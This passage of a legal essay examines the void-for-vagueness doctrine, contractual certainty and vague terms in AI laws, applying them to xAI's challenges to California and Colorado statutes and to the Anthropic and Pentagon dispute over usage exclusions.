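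California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show the police "credible and reliable" identification. Officers detained or arrested one man, Edward Lawson, about fifteen times in two years. The law didn't say what a person had to produce, so each officer decided on the spot whether Lawson had obeyed it. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck the law down and said the doctrine's requirement that legislatures set at least minimal guidelines for the people who enforce a law is more important than its requirement of notice.

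The argument from borderline cases omits this second ground, and a critic should add it. A cautious lender can comply with a law on "meaningful control" by paying for long reviews, so it has little reason to complain about lack of notice. It could still object if the regulator were free to call a rival's two-minute review meaningful and the lender's ten-minute review a sham.

### Laws that stood

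The Court has also upheld many vague laws. The Sherman Act makes it a crime to restrain trade, and the Court had read it as covering only undue restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), businessmen in the turpentine trade argued that nobody could know beforehand what a jury would consider undue. Justice Holmes replied that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. He gave the example of a killing, which may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous a jury later judges the act to have been.

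The opinion in *Connally* partly explains why "undue" restraint of trade survived when the "current rate" of wages did not. According to the opinion, vague words can be definite enough if they have a settled meaning in a trade or in earlier case law. For centuries, judges had been deciding which restraints of trade were reasonable.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court upheld an Illinois city's ban on wilfully making a noise or diversion beside a school that "disturbs or tends to disturb" its classes. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 demonstrators outside a high school. The Court conceded that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language", but people could judge the ordinance by its purpose and setting, since they could tell whether a noise interfered with lessons. Cincinnati's ban on conduct "annoying to persons passing by" looks only slightly vaguer, but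 it gave people no such purpose or setting to judge by.

The village of Hoffman Estates, near Chicago, required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside sold pipes and rolling papers near books and magazines about drugs. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the words plainly covered some of what Flipside sold, and that a shopkeeper knows how he markets his goods. It also explained why it judges some laws more strictly than others.

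The Court is more tolerant of vague laws with civil penalties, because the penalty for a mistake is less severe than a criminal conviction. It is also more tolerant of laws that regulate business, since companies can plan ahead and ask officials what a law means. It is strictest with laws that may restrict speech or other constitutional rights. Someone who is unsure whether a law forbids a protest may stay at home, and then the question never reaches a court.

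A requirement of intent can also help save a law, because someone who meant to do the forbidden thing can't easily claim that the law surprised him. After a truck exploded in the Holland Tunnel in New York, the Court upheld a federal rule that punished trucking companies for knowingly failing to keep dangerous chemicals out of tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". But a requirement of intent helps only if the law defines the forbidden act reasonably clearly. A ban on *deliberately* annoying passers-by would still leave unclear which passers-by count.

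Justice Neil Gorsuch argued against the distinction between civil and criminal penalties in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). Civil law can now take away somebody's home, livelihood or even liberty, he argued, while many crimes carry only modest punishments. He saw no good reason to require clearer laws for a small criminal fine than for closing a family's business. Most penalties in AI statutes are civil, so his view could matter a good deal to developers if other judges agree. Four justices who ruled the same way as Gorsuch applied the strict test on the narrower ground that deportation, the penalty in that case, is exceptionally severe.

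### Hard to prove or hard to define

In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court distinguished between a fact that is hard to prove and a law that leaves unclear which fact must be proved. Under a law against offering or requesting child sexual abuse images, prosecutors had to show that the defendant believed the material was of that kind, or wanted someone else to believe it. An appeals court had found the law vague, partly because it is hard to tell from someone's words what he believes. Justice Scalia replied that juries have to judge beliefs all the time. He thought a law was vague only if it left unclear what the jury was supposed to find, as laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct had done.

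A law that required a loan reviewer to open every file would not be vague in this sense. If the lender had lost its logs, it might be impossible to prove whether she opened a particular file, but everybody would know what the prosecution had to prove. The term "meaningful control" can leave that unclear, as it did with the 45-second review.

Scalia also remarked that people can imagine close cases under almost any law, and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt addresses them. This is right for close cases that depend on evidence. It is less convincing for true borderline cases, because the parties may agree on every fact, as Endicott pointed out about the burden of proof. So *Williams* resolves many of the hard cases that critics raise, those that are hard only because somebody is hiding something or kept poor records. The Court has mostly accepted that the others will remain.

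### The ordinary burglary

In 2012 Samuel Johnson, a felon, pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm. The offence usually carried at most ten years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act required at least fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The government counted Johnson's conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as one of the three. The Act listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies. It also had a catch-all, which lawyers call the residual clause, for any other felony involving conduct that carries a "serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else.

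The Supreme Court had long read the Act as being about the crime in general, not about what a particular criminal did. The judge therefore had to picture the "ordinary case" of possessing a shotgun like Johnson's and estimate how risky that was, rather than ask how dangerous Johnson had been with his own.

Scalia, writing for the Court in *Johnson*, asked whether a judge should identify the ordinary case of a crime by a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. The ordinary witness tamperer might offer a bribe or threaten violence. An attempted burglar might fight a security guard or run away at a shout of "Who's there?" After imagining the ordinary case, the judge had to decide whether its risk was serious enough, with no better guide than four named crimes that vary widely in danger.

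Scalia thought that each of these uncertainties might have been tolerable alone, but that together they left judges guessing. He also noted that the Court had tried to explain the clause in four cases since 2007, and lower courts still disagreed about which crimes it covered. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that resolving such disagreements is the Supreme Court's job, and that they don't justify striking down the law.

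Three years later, in *Dimaya*, the Court found the same two flaws in another clause by five votes to four. James Dimaya had lived lawfully in the United States since 1992 and had two burglary convictions. The government tried to deport him for a "crime of violence", which included any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" that the offender will use physical force. The government argued that this clause was clearer than the one in Johnson's case, partly because it did not follow a confusing list of crimes. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the list had failed to cure the problem but had not caused it. Appeal courts were divided over whether stealing from cars, statutory rape and running from the police were crimes of violence.

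Neither majority objected to the words "substantial risk" in themselves. The government had warned that dozens of state and federal laws used similar phrases and might also be struck down. Scalia replied that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply such a standard to "real-world conduct", and he repeated Holmes's remark about estimating matters of degree. A jury deciding whether a driver created a substantial risk knows his speed, the weather and who was in the road. The jurors may disagree about how much risk is substantial, but they are all judging the same actual conduct.

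Justice Clarence Thomas proposed to save the clause in Dimaya's case by reading it to cover what the defendant had actually done. Kagan thought the text ruled this out because it referred to the "nature" of an "offense". Judges would also have had to reconstruct crimes from court records, often many years later.

The distinction between real and imagined conduct applies readily to AI. Suppose one law fines a lender if its reviewer lacked meaningful control over a loan refusal, and another fines any lender that uses a type of system which, in the ordinary case, carries a substantial risk of escaping human control. A court could apply the first law by examining what the reviewer saw and did, but to apply the second it would have to decide whether the system's ordinary user is a bank with fifty trained reviewers or a start-up with one clerk. That makes the second law much more vulnerable to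 a vagueness challenge, even though its wording is no vaguer.

### A thousand dollars for a pound of sugar

The government defended the clause in Johnson's case by arguing that some crimes are plainly dangerous, so the clause has clear applications and courts can enforce it in those. This is also the easiest reply to the argument from borderline cases. Scalia agreed that some cases would be easy, but suspected that there were fewer than the government thought. For example, Connecticut's crime of rioting in a prison sounds violent, but it covers any "disorder", which could be a food fight in the cafeteria.

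More importantly, Scalia denied that a law is saved just because it clearly covers some cases. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Court had struck down a ban on grocers charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", even though anyone would call a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar unreasonable. Alito objected that a law is void only if it is vague in all its applications, and the Court had said something very similar in *Hoffman Estates*. Scalia thought that if Alito could describe the grocery law as vague in every application, the supposed requirement was a tautology, since any law the Court had found vague would meet it.

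This gives the critic's fifth step more support than the earlier discussion of heaps did. The grocery law and the residual clause are real laws that courts refused to enforce at all because of their defects in doubtful cases.

But the Court struck down the residual clause because judges had no workable method for deciding borderline cases, and eight years of trying had not given them one. The critic's fifth step depends instead on there being no line between the clear cases and the borderline ones. "Substantial risk" has no such line either, yet the Court expressly approved of applying that phrase to real conduct. The lack of a line is therefore not enough to make a law void for vagueness. That depends on how much of the law is in doubt and whether officials have anything to reason from in the doubtful cases.

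The easy reply also needs correcting. Clear breaches, such as approving unopened files, refute the logic of the fifth step, but they would not be enough to save a statute that required "meaningful control". If a court upheld the statute because of its clear cases, officials could still use it against everyone else, including lenders in borderline cases who might pay a fine rather than fight it. A defender of the statute would have to show that, when a review takes 45 seconds, "meaningful" gives the regulator and the lender a basis for argument other than their own preferences. The purpose of the review, banking practice, or a list of factors in the law might provide that basis.

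The vagueness doctrine applies only to laws, because it restrains governments. A company can't use it to escape a contract, and courts apply a separate requirement of certainty to contracts.

In Thomas's view, if the Constitution forbids vague laws at all, only a person whose own case is unclear can challenge one. He would have rejected Dimaya's challenge because he thought the law clearly covered Dimaya's burglaries. This view is appealing, since it is odd that a grocer charging a thousand dollars for sugar should go free because other grocers couldn't tell what they could charge. The majority has to answer that the doctrine also protects those other grocers, which makes more sense if its purpose is to restrain officials than if it is only to warn people.

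### Sheep, or other cattle

Thomas (2018), in *Sessions v. Dimaya*, also doubted that the doctrine has any basis in the Constitution. He argued that from the beginning until the end of the nineteenth century, American courts dealt with vague laws by reading criminal statutes narrowly, case by case. Legislatures can abolish that practice, as several states have, but they cannot abolish a constitutional doctrine.

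In his earlier opinion in *Johnson*, Thomas traced the modern doctrine to lawsuits by railway companies in the 1880s against laws that required "reasonable" fares. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine to strike down a law in 1914. According to Thomas, the justices have since used it to protect whichever rights they favoured, first the freedom of businesses from regulation and later rights in matters such as abortion and loitering. He noted that one of the first Congresses passed a law against carrying goods "usually vended to the Indians" without a licence, which looks at least as vague as the residual clause.

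Gorsuch, usually an ally of Thomas, disagrees with him about the history. Both discuss an old English law that imposed death for "stealing sheep, or other cattle". "Cattle" then covered many more animals than it does now, and the judges refused to apply the law to anything but sheep. Thomas treats this as a narrow reading. Gorsuch replies that the judges in effect struck out the words "or other cattle", and that Parliament then had to pass a new law that named bulls, cows and oxen. The difference may be smaller than either suggests, since a man accused of stealing a cow would have gone free on either reading of the case.

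Gorsuch defended striking down vague laws mainly by appeal to the separation of powers. The Constitution leaves new laws to elected legislators, who make them in public and after debate, through a process that is meant to be difficult. A legislature that passes a vague law can take the credit and leave the choices to prosecutors and judges, whom voters can hardly hold responsible. Gorsuch thought a judge could find no guidance on how to apply the clause in Dimaya's case from its text, structure or history, so any answer would be "Will, not judgment". He stressed that the remedy was modest, since Congress could add more crimes to its list or make any felony with a prison sentence of a certain length a ground for deportation.

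This conflicts with the earlier argument for delegation, that a court may be better placed than Parliament to decide about a chicken coop. The two can be reconciled if the legislature settles the policy and leaves only its application open. The British tyre rules had a fairly plain purpose, which the court could use. But a legislature can settle a policy more or less fully. Thomas was also not convinced that a vague deportation law delegates any legislative power, since there is some evidence that presidents could deport foreigners anyway.

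Others have complained for almost a century that the doctrine is itself vague. In 1931 the *Harvard Law Review* published a note titled "Indefinite Criteria of Definiteness in Statutes", and Justice Felix Frankfurter later remarked that indefiniteness is an indefinite concept. In 1960 Anthony Amsterdam, later a leading civil rights lawyer, argued that the Supreme Court used the doctrine largely as a buffer around other constitutional freedoms, so a law's wording often mattered less than the freedoms it threatened. Thomas sees a similar pattern in the cases but approves of it much less.

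It is hard to predict which laws courts will strike down for vagueness. Nobody can say how many conflicting decisions make a clause hopelessly vague, and the Court needed five attempts to decide that the residual clause was. Courts still enforce the ban on vague laws despite these borderline cases, so critics of AI commitments have little basis for arguing that borderline cases alone make a vague standard unenforceable.

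### Grey areas in Europe and Canada

The European Court of Human Rights cannot strike down a national law, but it can rule that a state violated someone's rights by applying a law that was too unclear. Its usual test, from *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), is that a law must be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. The court added that complete certainty is impossible and that trying for it can make law too rigid. The newspaper, which had challenged an order blocking its article about the drug thalidomide, won for a reason other than vagueness.

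*Cantoni v. France* (1996) comes closest to a direct ruling on the argument from borderline cases. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicines, and a court convicted a supermarket manager, Michel Cantoni, of selling products such as vitamin C. He complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The European court accepted that such definitions often have grey areas at the edges, but held that this does not make a criminal law unacceptable if it is clear in the large majority of cases. It also expected more of Cantoni than of an ordinary shopper, because people who run a business can take advice and should take special care over its legal risks.

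That version of the "clear core" reply is better than the one the American government tried, because it depends on how many cases are clear, not just whether any are. It also fits AI developers, who employ lawyers and know their products better than any regulator does. Its weakness is that "the large majority of cases" has to mean cases that actually arise, and for a new kind of AI system there may be too few to judge whether most are clear.

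In *Hashman and Harrup v. United Kingdom* (1999), English courts had ordered two protesters who disrupted a fox hunt not to repeat behaviour that most of their fellow citizens would consider wrong. The European Court of Human Rights found the order too vague for the protesters to know what they had to stop doing. It contrasted the order with an Austrian law against conduct likely to cause annoyance, which it had accepted because the law described conduct by its effects. By that reasoning, the court might also have accepted Cincinnati's ordinance, which the US Supreme Court struck down.

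Canada's test is easier to pass. In *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society* (1992), prosecutors accused pharmacists of conspiring to lessen competition "unduly". The Supreme Court of Canada held that a law is too vague only if it does not give "sufficient guidance for legal debate", meaning that lawyers and judges could not reach a conclusion about it by reasoned analysis. "Unduly" passed because courts could examine the market's structure and the firms' behaviour. Justice Charles Gonthier thought that the law should mark out an area of risk but did not have to tell people exactly when they would be guilty. He thought that people have notice partly because they know that the law covers what they are doing, as nearly everyone knows about killing, even though very few have read the criminal code.

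Some laws do fail the Canadian test. Later in 1992 the same court struck down a rule that allowed judges to refuse bail in the "public interest", because the phrase gave lawyers no criteria to debate. A law requiring meaningful human control of loan decisions would probably pass, since both sides could bring evidence about how long reviewers had, what they could see and how often they overruled the system. The lender might still have been unable to predict the result, but predictability matters less under the Canadian test than under the European one.

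### State AI laws in court

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged at least two state AI laws for vagueness. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish "a high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve listed topics such as where the data came from and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It complained that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", and that developers couldn't know what else they had to disclose because the list of topics was not exhaustive.

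In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on. In his order, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on vagueness. He thought that even if "high-level summary" was unclear alone, the twelve topics explained it. Earlier decisions had upheld laws with no list of factors, so he thought an incomplete list was probably good enough. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

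The last point is weak, because people often use vague words easily and still get stuck on borderline cases. "Data point" seems the more serious problem, because developers have to say how many they used. A novel could be one data point or a hundred thousand, depending on whether one counts books or words. The law lets developers give a rough range but doesn't specify what to count. Industry usage may settle this, though, and Bernal noted that xAI had not alleged that the terms were unclear to people in the industry.

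The judge left some questions open, including whether the law covers data that a company used to develop a model but not to train it. He also declined to decide whether developers must report on systems they license from others, since xAI had not said that it had any. xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself, so it could not rely on uncertainty about how the law applied to other companies. In practice, this rules out many challenges based on borderline cases, because a company usually has to face such a case itself before it can object.

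Other developers seem to have managed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute does not say how detailed the summary must be, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted rather general ones by January. xAI posted its own the day after it sued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). None of these companies could be sure that it had disclosed enough. California's attorney general had issued no guidance when Sokhansanj wrote, and would probably have to enforce the law through a general statute on unfair competition, which leaves him a lot of choice about whom to pursue. xAI took its case to a federal appeal court, which heard it on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies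 to reveal their training data?*

The other challenge was xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people. xAI objected to terms including "algorithmic discrimination", "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The objection to "reasonable care" seems very unlikely to succeed, since the law has required reasonable care for centuries. "Algorithmic discrimination" is newer and more disputed, and companies have less settled practice to guide them.

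xAI relied on both grounds of the doctrine. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, and the company argued that its "vagueness invites arbitrary enforcement", as Mealey's quotes the complaint in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. It also objected that the legislature had left key terms for the attorney general to define in later regulations, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Gorsuch might sympathize with that. But regulations published in advance give companies the notice that Edward Lawson never had, and they bind the official who wrote them until he changes them.

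No court ruled on these arguments before Colorado replaced the law. In April 2026 a magistrate judge paused enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned motion to block the Act, Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Both xAI and the attorney general had asked for the pause. The legislature then passed a new law that dropped many of the disputed provisions. EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that this might leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over.

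The new wording is not obviously more precise. The old Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, and the new one covers those that "materially influence" it, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Neither phrase settles whether the law applies when a reviewer reads a system's recommendation and then goes through the file herself. The more useful changes are probably that regulations are now compulsory instead of optional and that the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

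AI laws can face constitutional challenges even if everyone understands them. Minnesota banned tools that "nudify" photographs of people, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each use. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objected that the ban was broad enough to cover people who edit pictures of themselves. A judge refused xAI's request for an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue. He later declined to block the law because he thought the public interest in preventing harm from sexualized images strongly favoured the state, as Law360 reported in *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. In Montana, a federal judge ruled on free speech grounds for a political committee accused of breaking a law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. More precise definitions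 would not necessarily have saved that law, because a legislature can define speech precisely and still have no right to forbid it.

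## Vague terms in contracts and corporate promises

Contract law has a requirement of certainty, the counterpart of the ban on vague laws. Section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, requires the terms to be "reasonably certain". Terms meet this standard if a court can use them to decide whether someone broke the contract and what remedy to give.

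This requirement is easier to satisfy than the third step of the argument from borderline cases, because it depends on what a court can work out afterwards rather than what the parties could have known beforehand.

Some promises are still too vague to enforce. A New York architect named Ditmars told his draftsman, Varney, that if he helped to finish some overdue jobs he would get a "fair share of my profits" on 1 January. Varney got no share. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court refused to enforce the promise, because a fair share could be almost any amount. Paying nothing was presumably a clear breach, but the court also needed a way to work out how much Varney was owed. Benjamin Cardozo, by then a judge on that court, thought such promises were not always too vague, and suggested that in some occupations an employee might be able to prove a customary percentage.

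### Best efforts and bad quarters

Courts enforce many promises that look almost as vague as Ditmars's. In 1972 the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands and promised to use its "best efforts" to maintain a high volume of sales, with the seller earning 50 cents a barrel. Three years later Falstaff's new owner cut Ballantine's advertising from about $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed distribution centres. Falstaff recovered, but Ballantine's sales collapsed.

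In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), a federal appeals court held that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but had to give fair regard to Ballantine's sales when pursuing its own profits. The court did not have to specify how much advertising would have been enough. It also approved a damages estimate that compared Ballantine's sales with those of two similar beers, the kind of benchmark that Varney lacked.

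A Delaware court applied the term "reasonable best efforts" in *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008). Hexion had agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, for $10.6 billion and to use its reasonable best efforts to complete the financing. When Huntsman's results fell, Hexion hired advisers to assess whether the combined company would be insolvent, which would give the banks a reason not to lend. Choi and Triantis (2010) recount in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that the judge reprimanded Hexion for picking and influencing its experts to get the opinion it wanted. He found a knowing and intentional breach, so Hexion could not limit its liability to the $325 million fee in the contract. The case was clear because collecting evidence for a lender to refuse a loan is not a reasonable effort to get it.

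According to Adams on Contract Drafting's *A New Taxonomy of Vagueness in Contracts*, American courts treat "best efforts," "reasonable efforts" and similar phrases as all meaning reasonable efforts, while English and Canadian courts have tried and failed to distinguish them. Lawyers still sometimes draft as though "best" efforts demanded more than "reasonable" ones. If the article is right, replacing "meaningful" human control with "effective" or "genuine" control would probably achieve very little.

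Takeover agreements usually include a material adverse change clause, which lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a serious setback before the deal closes. In *IBP v. Tyson Foods* (2001), Tyson tried to back out of buying a meatpacker after a bad quarter. The Delaware court ordered it to go ahead, holding that a buyer with long-term plans can withdraw only over an unexpected setback that is "durationally significant". In 2018 the same court let a buyer abandon its purchase of the drug maker Akorn, whose profits had fallen steeply for a full year with no sign of recovery. Neither ruling set a numerical threshold, and lawyers still argue over which measure of earnings to use, but they can now compare a new case with one setback that justified withdrawal and one that did not.

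In *What "Vague" Means in the Context of Interpreting Contracts*, on his site Adams on Contract Drafting, Ken Adams observes that judges rarely discuss borderline cases. They look at what a party did and decide whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. He concludes that the sorites paradox is irrelevant to contracts, which seems too quick. A lender that cut its loan reviews by one second a week would create a sorites series. But he is right that a court would see only the review time the lender had reached when the customer sued.

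### Reading unclear words against their author

When a contract term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the one that counts against the party who supplied the wording. In *Houghton v. Trafalgar Insurance* (1954), an English insurer had excluded accidents that happened while a car carried a "load" greater than it was built for. The insured car was carrying six people but had only five seats. The court held that "load" did not clearly cover an extra passenger, so the insurer had to pay.

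This rule can settle cases where both sides agree on the facts, which the burden of proof cannot do. It is also fair to the party who had no say in the wording. However, courts use it mostly for standard forms, often only as a last resort, and give it little weight when two well-advised companies have written a clause together. It is also better suited to ambiguity than to matters of degree. If a lender drafted "meaningful control", a court could lean towards requiring longer reviews, but it would still have to decide how long they should be.

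### Why companies choose vague words

Vague terms are common even in takeovers worth billions of dollars, where both sides can afford careful drafting. The usual explanation is cost. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2005) describes vague terms as moving expense from the "front end" of a contract, negotiation, to the "back end", possible litigation. Writing "material adverse change" saves the parties from listing every possible disaster, and if one happens, a court decides whether the term covers it.

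Choi and Triantis think this explains only part of the practice. In its agreement to buy Wyeth, the drug company Pfizer restricted new hires who would earn $215,000 or more, but left "material adverse effect" vague. A threshold for a fall in revenue or share price would be easy to specify and check. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the 2008 financial crisis, lawyers predicted that parties would switch to such thresholds, but few did.

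Choi and Triantis suggest that the expense of litigation can itself be useful, because it discourages weak claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer cancels a deal by alleging a material adverse change, and the seller would gain $100 million by winning in court. A seller whose business is still sound has an 80% chance of winning, and a seller whose business has collapsed has a 20% chance. Suing costs $30 million. The seller can then expect to gain

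- 0.8 × 100 − 30 = $50 million if the business is sound, so it sues;
- 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −$10 million if the business has collapsed, so it doesn't.

If suing cost $5 million, both sellers would sue, and if it cost $90 million, neither would. Between $20 million and $80 million, only the seller with the good claim sues. A buyer who foresees this has less reason to cancel without good grounds. A precise trigger, such as a 15% drop in quarterly earnings, would be cheaper to enforce, but it would sometimes release the buyer after a harmless dip or bind it to a ruined company. The parties can also change the amount at stake by fixing damages in advance, and the cost of a dispute by choosing arbitration.

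The argument doesn't apply to many promises about AI. A customer who loses $5,000 because a lender wrongly refused her a loan will not spend $30,000 on a lawsuit, however strong her case is. The lender knows that litigation costs deter customers like her from bringing good claims as well as bad ones.

People also choose vague terms for less admirable reasons. Choi and Triantis mention that bankers whose fees depend on a signed deal may prefer words that hide a disagreement, and that anyone who asks for precision may look as if they expect a fight. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises drafters to ask first whether a vague term would give their own side a material strategic advantage, and to choose it if so. A government or company that receives a vague promise about AI might ask whether the vagueness gives the other side such an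 advantage.

### Boasts and empty promises

Many corporate promises are unenforceable because they are puffery, praise so general that no sensible person would rely on it. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan alone was puffery. The court found that it became a misleading claim of fact when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim had influenced customers.

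Investors can also struggle to sue over vague corporate statements. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders of a health insurer alleged that it had praised its commitment to obeying the law while breaking Medicare rules. The court found such statements too generic for investors to rely on. An AI developer that says safety is its highest priority could probably use the same defence.

A promise can be vague without being puffery. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co.* (1893), a company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and added that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. The deposit showed that the company meant its promise seriously, but the advertisement left unclear how long the protection would last. The English judges suggested different periods. Louisa Carlill won under any of them because she had fallen ill while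 still using the ball.

Other promises fail because the person making them remains free to decide whether to perform. A creditor in *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895) agreed not to collect a debt "until such time as I want my money". The court held that he had promised nothing. His words weren't very vague, since he would have known when he wanted his money, but nobody could have proved that he had broken the promise.

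A clause that depends on one side's judgment can still bind that side if a court can review the judgment. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could arrange leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller argued that this didn't commit the developer to anything, but California's supreme court ruled that he had to judge the leases honestly. He would have broken the contract if he had called excellent leases unsatisfactory because he had found cheaper land.

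Having an adjudicator therefore often matters more than the choice of words. "Best efforts" constrained Falstaff because Ballantine's seller could sue and the judges could examine Falstaff's accounts. Unless a statute makes its safety framework binding, a company that is the only judge of its published pledge can decide every borderline case in its own favour, and most clear ones too.

### Two exclusions from "all lawful uses"

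The best-known contract dispute over vague terms is between the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's military usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work but always forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

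The department had evidently found these terms acceptable, since it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while they were in force. But in autumn 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the department's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, then traded draft clauses for three months.

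Anthropic rejected what officials called their final offer on 26 February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) quotes the company's complaint about "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If that was accurate, the offer had the same flaw as the creditor's promise in *Strong v. Sheffield*, and defining "autonomous" would not have fixed it. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

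The exclusions had borderline cases. Anthropic and reporters described the weapons exclusion in several ways, including "lethal autonomous warfare", "fully autonomous weapons" and weapons that fire with no human involvement. These descriptions do not cover quite the same things. For example, an officer might switch on a missile-defence system that then fires by itself at incoming missiles. Because a human switched it on and its targets are machines, the system might fall outside the exclusion under one description and inside it under another.

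Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes a harder case, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which reportedly use AI to produce long target lists that a person approves before any strike. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, thinks such systems fall outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon, even though they have largely automated the choice of targets. The limits of the surveillance exclusion are also unclear. Asaro points out that asking an AI to examine any mass collection of data could, in some sense, count as mass surveillance.

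### Grey areas or a veto?

Officials objected to the vagueness of the exclusions. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a senior official saw considerable grey area around both, and thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. But the department also called the terms "unduly restrictive", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), which is a different objection. A definition, a list of examples or a quick way to settle doubtful cases should help someone troubled by grey areas, but someone who objects to any restriction will like a precise one no better, and may like it less because it leaves no room for a favourable reading.

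Most of the evidence points to the second objection. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes Hegseth's January directive, which called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". At a meeting in February he told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" with its system. He seems to have understood exactly what the surveillance exclusion ruled out, and to have wanted to do it.

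ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reported, however, that the department's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, the department would have given up little by agreeing not to do what each exclusion clearly covered, and only the borderline cases would have mattered. Asaro offers a generous reading of the complaint about grey areas, that surveillance really is impossible to define now, and a pessimistic one, that officials wanted to do these things and preferred not to say so.

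The two objections also overlap, because a vague limit gives power to whoever interprets it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call during a missile attack. But that problem concerns who decides and how fast, and the parties could have resolved it by letting the commander decide and the company object later. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

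The phrase "all lawful uses" would also have left grey areas. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" work on what counts as illegal surveillance of Americans. Under a contract that permits whatever is lawful, every doubtful case goes to those lawyers, most of whom work for the government. The phrase is no more precise than Anthropic's wording, but the department gets to interpret it.

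If the exclusions had stayed in the contract, a court would probably have found them certain enough to enforce. Using Claude to select and fire at people without supervision would have been a clear breach, and Anthropic could have asked to end the agreement. In doubtful cases, the rule that ambiguous terms are read against their drafter might have favoured the department, because Anthropic wrote the policy. That argument would have been weaker, though, because the two sides exchanged drafts.

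Detecting a breach would have been harder than defining one. The court found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. So the department would have interpreted the exclusions first, and its interpretation would usually have been final, because a breach would have reached a judge only if somebody had revealed it.

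### What the courts decided

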